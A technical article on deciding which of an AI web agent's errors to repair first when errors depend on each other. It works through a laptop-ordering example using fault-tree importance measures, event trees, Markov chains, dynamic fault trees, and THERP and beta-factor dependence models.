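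A run that stops before the form has no saved state at the form to restore, but an evaluator can still start the agent at the clean checkpoint. SeeAct never reached the form in WebSuite's laptop order, so this test would show whether the form would have stopped it too.

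## Calculating which action to fix when errors depend on each other

A developer with time for one repair needs to know which repair would let the agent complete the most orders. Replay can show which repair would fix a single failed run, but developers usually start with error counts from the logs of many runs. If one error makes another more likely, the most frequent error may be the wrong one to fix.

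### A count that ranks two repairs wrongly

Suppose the agent opens the wrong result in 10% of its runs of the laptop order and never goes back, so those runs fail. The wrong laptop comes from an outside seller with an unfamiliar shipping form, and the agent gets that form wrong in 90% of these runs. In the other runs, it gets the shipping form wrong 8% of the time.

| Result | Form | Share of runs | Order |
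|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.90 × 0.92 = 82.8% | Succeeds |
| Right | Wrong | 0.90 × 0.08 = 7.2% | Fails |
| Wrong | Right | 0.10 × 0.10 = 1.0% | Fails |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.10 × 0.90 = 9.0% | Fails |

Fixing result selection would help more than fixing the form, even though the agent chooses the wrong result in only 10% of runs and fails at the form in 16.2%. If it always opened the right result, it would meet only the familiar form and complete 92% of orders, compared with 90% if it always filled in the form correctly. A developer who counts failed actions would work on the form instead, but more than half of the form errors occur in orders that had already failed because the agent opened the wrong result.

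Counting only the first error in each run gives 10% for the result and 7.2% for the form, which ranks them correctly. It slightly overstates the gain from fixing the result, which is 9.2 points instead of 10 because 8% of the rescued runs would then fail at the form. The overstatement can be larger in practice. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 34 of them, the model found a second fault that did not stem from the first and also contributed to the failure.

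A safer method is to compare each step's failure rate among the runs that did everything before it correctly. If the agent never recovers from an error, its overall success rate is the product of the corresponding success rates. Perfecting a step raises its factor to 1, so fixing the step with the highest failure rate helps most. Here the rates are 10% for the result and 8% for the form. If the form's rate were 10.5%, the first-error count would still be higher for the result (10% of runs against 9.45%), but fixing the form would help more.

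The two errors mostly occur in the same runs, so multiplying the steps' overall success rates, 90% and 83.8%, underestimates how many orders will succeed. The result, 75.4%, is more than seven percentage points too low.

### Importance measures

Reliability engineers use importance measures to rank the events in a fault tree. *A Hybrid Real-Time Framework for Efficient Fussell-Vesely Importance Evaluation* (2024) describes Fussell-Vesely importance as the most common one. It is the share of the top event's probability that comes from minimal cut sets containing the event:

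FV(i) = P(a minimal cut set containing i occurs) / P(top event).

Birnbaum importance is the difference that the event makes to the chance of failure:

B(i) = P(top event, if i is certain) − P(top event, if i is impossible).

Stamatelatos and colleagues also describe risk reduction worth, which is how much the probability of the top event would fall if the event could not happen. In the laptop order, either error is enough to ruin the order, and 17.2% of orders fail:

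| Measure | Wrong result | Form error |
|---|---|---|
| Fussell-Vesely | 10 / 17.2 = 58% | 16.2 / 17.2 = 94% |
| Birnbaum | 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 | 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 |
| Risk reduction worth | 17.2 − 8 = 9.2 points | 17.2 − 10 = 7.2 points |

Risk reduction worth directly shows which action to fix. Fussell-Vesely importance is misleading here because the form's score includes the 9% of runs in which both errors occurred. The two percentages add up to more than 100% for the same reason.

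Birnbaum importance comes closer to showing which action to fix because it compares outcomes with and without the error, but it ignores how often the error happens. It gives the value of each percentage point of improvement. Reducing wrong selections from 10% to 9% would save 0.92 percentage points of orders, and reducing errors on the familiar form from 8% to 7% would save 0.90. Multiplying these values by the full error rates, 10 and 8 points, gives the risk reduction worth of each error, 9.2 and 7.2 points.

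### The reason the errors coincide can reverse the ranking

Stamatelatos and colleagues note that analysts normally calculate risk reduction worth by setting one event's probability to zero and holding the others constant. Applying this method to the overall rates would keep the form's failure rate at 16.2% even after the developer repaired result selection. The predicted success rate would then be 83.8%, so repairing the form (90%) would look much better.

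That prediction is wrong for a cascade, in which the wrong laptop leads to the unfamiliar form, but it would be right if both errors had a common cause. Suppose one order in ten is confusingly worded, which makes the agent choose the wrong laptop and, in 90% of these runs, also enter the wrong address. Opening the right result would then leave the address errors in place, and only 83.8% of orders would succeed.

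The logs contain the same counts in both cases, so no formula applied to those counts can show which repair to make. *A variance-based importance index for systems with dependent components* (2024) notes that researchers have extended Birnbaum's measure to dependent components. A developer still has to find out why the errors occur together, which replay can show. With the selection corrected, the form would fail in about 8% of the affected runs if the errors are a cascade and in about 90% if they share a cause.

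### Recovery and event trees

An event tree follows a run forward from a starting event and splits at each later event that could go either way. Each branch's probability depends on the branches before it, and the chain rule gives the probability of each path.

Suppose the agent now goes back after half of its wrong selections and opens the right laptop. In those runs, its history is longer and contains the wrong product's details, so it gets the form wrong 30% of the time.

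| Result | Undone? | Form | Share of runs | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | – | Right | 0.90 × 0.92 = 82.8% | Succeeds |
| Right | – | Wrong | 0.90 × 0.08 = 7.2% | Fails |
| Wrong | Yes | Right | 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.70 = 3.5% | Succeeds |
| Wrong | Yes | Wrong | 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 1.5% | Fails |
| Wrong | No | Either | 0.10 × 0.50 = 5.0% | Fails |

The agent completes 86.3% of orders and fails 13.7%. A developer can attribute 7.2 percentage points of the failures to the form and 5 to the uncorrected selection, although the failures in the second group also depended on the agent not going back.

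No single action explains the other 1.5 points. These orders would have succeeded if the agent had filled in the form correctly, so the form error is decisive in each of them. But at its usual 8% error rate, the agent would have failed at the form in only 0.4 points of these runs. The remaining 1.1 points also depended on the earlier wrong selection.

Recovery also changes which repair is best:

| Repair | Success without recovery | Success with half of the errors undone |
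|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 86.3% |
| Always open the right result | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Always fill in the form correctly | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Undo every wrong selection | 89.8% | 89.8% |

Fixing the form is now the better repair, because half of the wrong selections no longer ruin the order by themselves. Counting first errors in all runs still gives 10% for the selection and 7.2% for the form, which would mislead the developer. Counting them only in failed runs gives 6.5% for the selection and 7.2% for the form, which ranks the two repairs correctly.

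Rare branches are difficult to get enough data for. In 100 runs, about five would contain an undone selection. If the form failed in two of those five, the 95% confidence interval for the form's failure rate in such runs would be about 5% to 85%. Reducing the margin to 13 percentage points either way would take about 50 runs with an undone selection, or 1,000 attempts at the order. The number of paths also grows quickly, and a tree of 20 events with two outcomes each has more than a million.

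### Markov chains

A Markov chain avoids some of this growth by grouping situations into states and assuming that the next state depends only on the current one. Wang and colleagues describe a simple chain for agents with three states, which correspond to being on course, off course and beyond recovery. At each step, the run moves between them with these probabilities:

| Current state | Next: on course | Next: off course | Next: failed |
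|---|---|---|---|
| On course | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Off course | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In their illustration, the agent makes an error in 3% of steps (q), and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of becoming irreversible (b). If the agent never recovers, about 11% of runs avoid failure through 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of recovering per step (r), about 64% of runs do. Halving the error rate without adding recovery would raise the share from about 11% to only about 31%, so with these numbers a developer should work on recovery first.

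Measuring r requires successful runs as well as failed ones. In the failed runs Wang and colleagues studied, the agents responded to trouble in 34 cases, usually by retrying or making a new plan, and never fully removed the error. r could still be above zero, because runs with a complete recovery would often have succeeded and been left out of the sample.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) introduces a method for fitting a larger chain to an agent's logs. It groups similar steps into states, counts the moves between them and calculates the chance of eventual success as

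R = e N s, with N = (I − Q)⁻¹.

Here e marks the starting state, Q contains the probabilities of moving between unfinished states, N contains the expected number of visits to each state, and s contains the chance of finishing successfully directly from each state. The same quantities give an estimate of what a small repair would achieve:

gain ≈ expected visits to the repaired state × probability moved × difference in the chance of success.

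In the order with recovery, the agent has a 92% chance of success after opening the right result and a 35% chance after opening the wrong one (0.50 × 0.70). It makes this choice once per run, so eliminating its 10% chance of choosing wrong would raise the success rate by 1 × 0.10 × (0.92 − 0.35) = 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points, which matches the event tree.

The result depends on how the developer defines the states. If "filling in the form for the right laptop" is one state, it mixes runs that went straight there (8% failures) with runs that took a detour (30%). The average is 9.2%, so the chain predicts that perfect selection would complete 90.8% of orders instead of 92%. Separate states for the two groups fix this, but an agent's history can differ in many ways, and each added state leaves fewer runs for estimating each probability.

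*Measuring the Unmeasurable* tests for this problem by comparing the chain with one whose next state depends on the last two. It also checks whether the chain predicts when successes occur. On 15 artificial sets of runs with a two-step memory, the comparison rejected all 15 chains, while the timing check rejected none. A chain can therefore predict when an agent succeeds and still be wrong about how one step affects another.

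The method predicted success rates to within 5.3 percentage points on runs it had not used for fitting, but those runs came from artificial Markov chains, and real agents may not behave like Markov chains. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) reports transition probabilities from 347 tasks by a real agent, which moved from executing an action to verifying it only 2.1% of the time. The one pattern significantly associated with failure was planning, exploring and planning again. That pattern spans three steps, so probabilities of moving from one step to the next don't capture its effect. The states also describe the agent's type of activity, not whether it was on course, which a developer needs to know to rank repairs.

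### Dynamic fault trees

Dugan, Bavuso and Boyd described dynamic fault trees in 1992. According to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), the aim was to combine a Markov model's ability to represent change over time with the familiar form of a fault tree. Two of the gates that dynamic fault trees add are useful for agents.

A priority-AND gate produces its output only if its inputs occur in a given order. Stamatelatos and colleagues illustrate it with a machine that has a spare part and a switch for bringing the spare into use. If the switch breaks before the main part does, the machine fails when the main part fails, but if the switch breaks afterward, the spare is already running. Similarly, an agent that loses its tool for reading product names before it opens the wrong laptop can't notice the mistake, but losing the tool after correcting the mistake does no harm.

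A functional-dependency gate represents an event that forces others to happen, as when a server outage makes every later action fail. *Formal Probabilistic Analysis of Dynamic Fault Trees in HOL4* (2018) contains a computer-checked proof that the gate behaves like an OR gate, because the dependent event can occur by itself or because of the trigger. The wrong laptop makes a form error likely but not certain, so it needs the more general gate in *One Net Fits All* (2018), which passes the failure on with a probability p. If the form would also fail by itself with probability k, the combined probability is

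1 − (1 − k)(1 − p).

For the order without recovery, k is 8% and the combined probability is 90%, so p is about 89%.

The software solves such a tree by converting it into a Markov chain, and Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components. They can list a spacecraft's components in advance, but a web agent may open pages the analyst never considered. Their conversion also keeps the static tree's assumption that faults persist, so the analyst has to add transitions by hand if the agent can go back to the results page.

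### THERP's levels of dependence between human actions

Engineers in the nuclear industry faced a similar problem with human operators, who may make a second mistake because of the first. Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) defines five levels of dependence between successive actions. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five fit one formula:

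P(second action fails | first failed) = a + (1 − a)k,

where k is the second action's failure rate without any dependence and a is the degree of dependence. This is algebraically the same as the formula for the gate above, with a in place of p. For two actions that each have a 5% base error rate, it gives:

| Dependence | a | Second fails after the first has failed | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
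| Zero | 0 | 5.0% | 0.25% |
| Low | 1/20 | 9.75% | 0.49% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 18.6% | 0.93% |
| High | 1/2 | 52.5% | 2.6% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 5.0% |

If the second action checks the first, the last column is the rate at which errors get past the check. The choice of level can therefore change the estimate twentyfold.

An analyst chooses the level of dependence by judging how closely the actions are related in time, place and function. These criteria suit an operator at a control panel better than a web agent, because two of an agent's actions may be far apart in time and still depend on the same misreading of the order. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since developed a model for its IDHEAS-ECA method in which the analyst asks how the first failure changes the context of the second. This model is easier to apply to an agent because the agent's history and the current page are recorded.

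The levels themselves have little evidence behind them. Yang and Park point out that the THERP handbook gave no documented technical basis for the values and recommended revising them, yet engineers have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Their own formula estimates a from counts:

a = (m − wk) / [w(1 − k)],

where w is the number of runs in which the first action failed and m is the number in which both failed. They applied it to student operators on a nuclear plant simulator and obtained values from about 20% to 100% for eight pairs of actions, with 12 to 16 trials per pair. One estimate of 100% came from a single trial in which the first action failed.

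The formula works equally well on agents' logs. Wang and colleagues cite figures showing that SWE-agent, a coding agent, eventually succeeded in editing a file 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one failed edit. Taking 9.5% as the base failure rate gives a degree of dependence of about 37%, between THERP's moderate and high levels. But some files are harder to edit than others, so part of this dependence may come from the task rather than the earlier error.

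### The beta factor for common causes

The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause shared with similar components. If two checks each miss an error with probability p, and a shared cause always defeats both, then

P(both miss it) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]².

Suppose the agent checks the cart and later the confirmation page, and each check misses a wrong laptop 10% of the time. If the checks were independent, both would miss it 1% of the time. If half of each check's misses have a shared cause, such as misreading "M3" as "M3 Pro", both miss it about 5.3% of the time. Adding a third check with the same weakness would lower the chance that every check misses it only to about 5.0%. The developer would gain more by removing the misreading or asking the customer to approve the order.

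Stamatelatos and colleagues reserve the beta factor for causes that the tree does not already contain. An analyst who knows about the misreading should therefore add it to the tree as a separate event and use β for the remaining shared causes. The factor also treats the components as interchangeable, which is reasonable for identical pumps but less so for a click and a form. A cascade would also raise the estimate of β, because the logs would again contain two failures in the same run.

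### Few runs and frequently replaced models

Fault trees for engineered systems can often work with imprecise data. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past analyses, fewer than 20% of the events accounted for more than 90% of the top event's probability. Events often differed in importance by a factor of ten or more, so better data would rarely have changed their ranking.

The two errors in the laptop order are much closer. In the version without recovery, the ranking depends on whether the agent's failure rate is higher at the result (10%) or at the familiar form (8%). Detecting that difference with 80% probability, the usual target, would take about 3,400 runs. If the rates were 20% and 5%, about 80 runs would be enough.

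A developer could collect more data by combining runs from several shops or models, but the rates may differ between them. For each component, Stamatelatos and colleagues advise using data on the same type of failure in a similar environment. They add that the uncertainty from an imperfect match can be much larger than the statistical uncertainty.

AI companies also replace their models every few months. Vesely and colleagues treat a redesigned system as a new one that needs its own analysis. If a new model opened the wrong result in only 3% of runs but still failed at the familiar form 8% of the time, the developer should repair the form instead. The new model might also check the product name where the old one did not, which would change the fault tree's structure as well as its probabilities. For most developers, testing each new model on about 80 orders and looking for large differences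 is therefore more practical than estimating small ones precisely.
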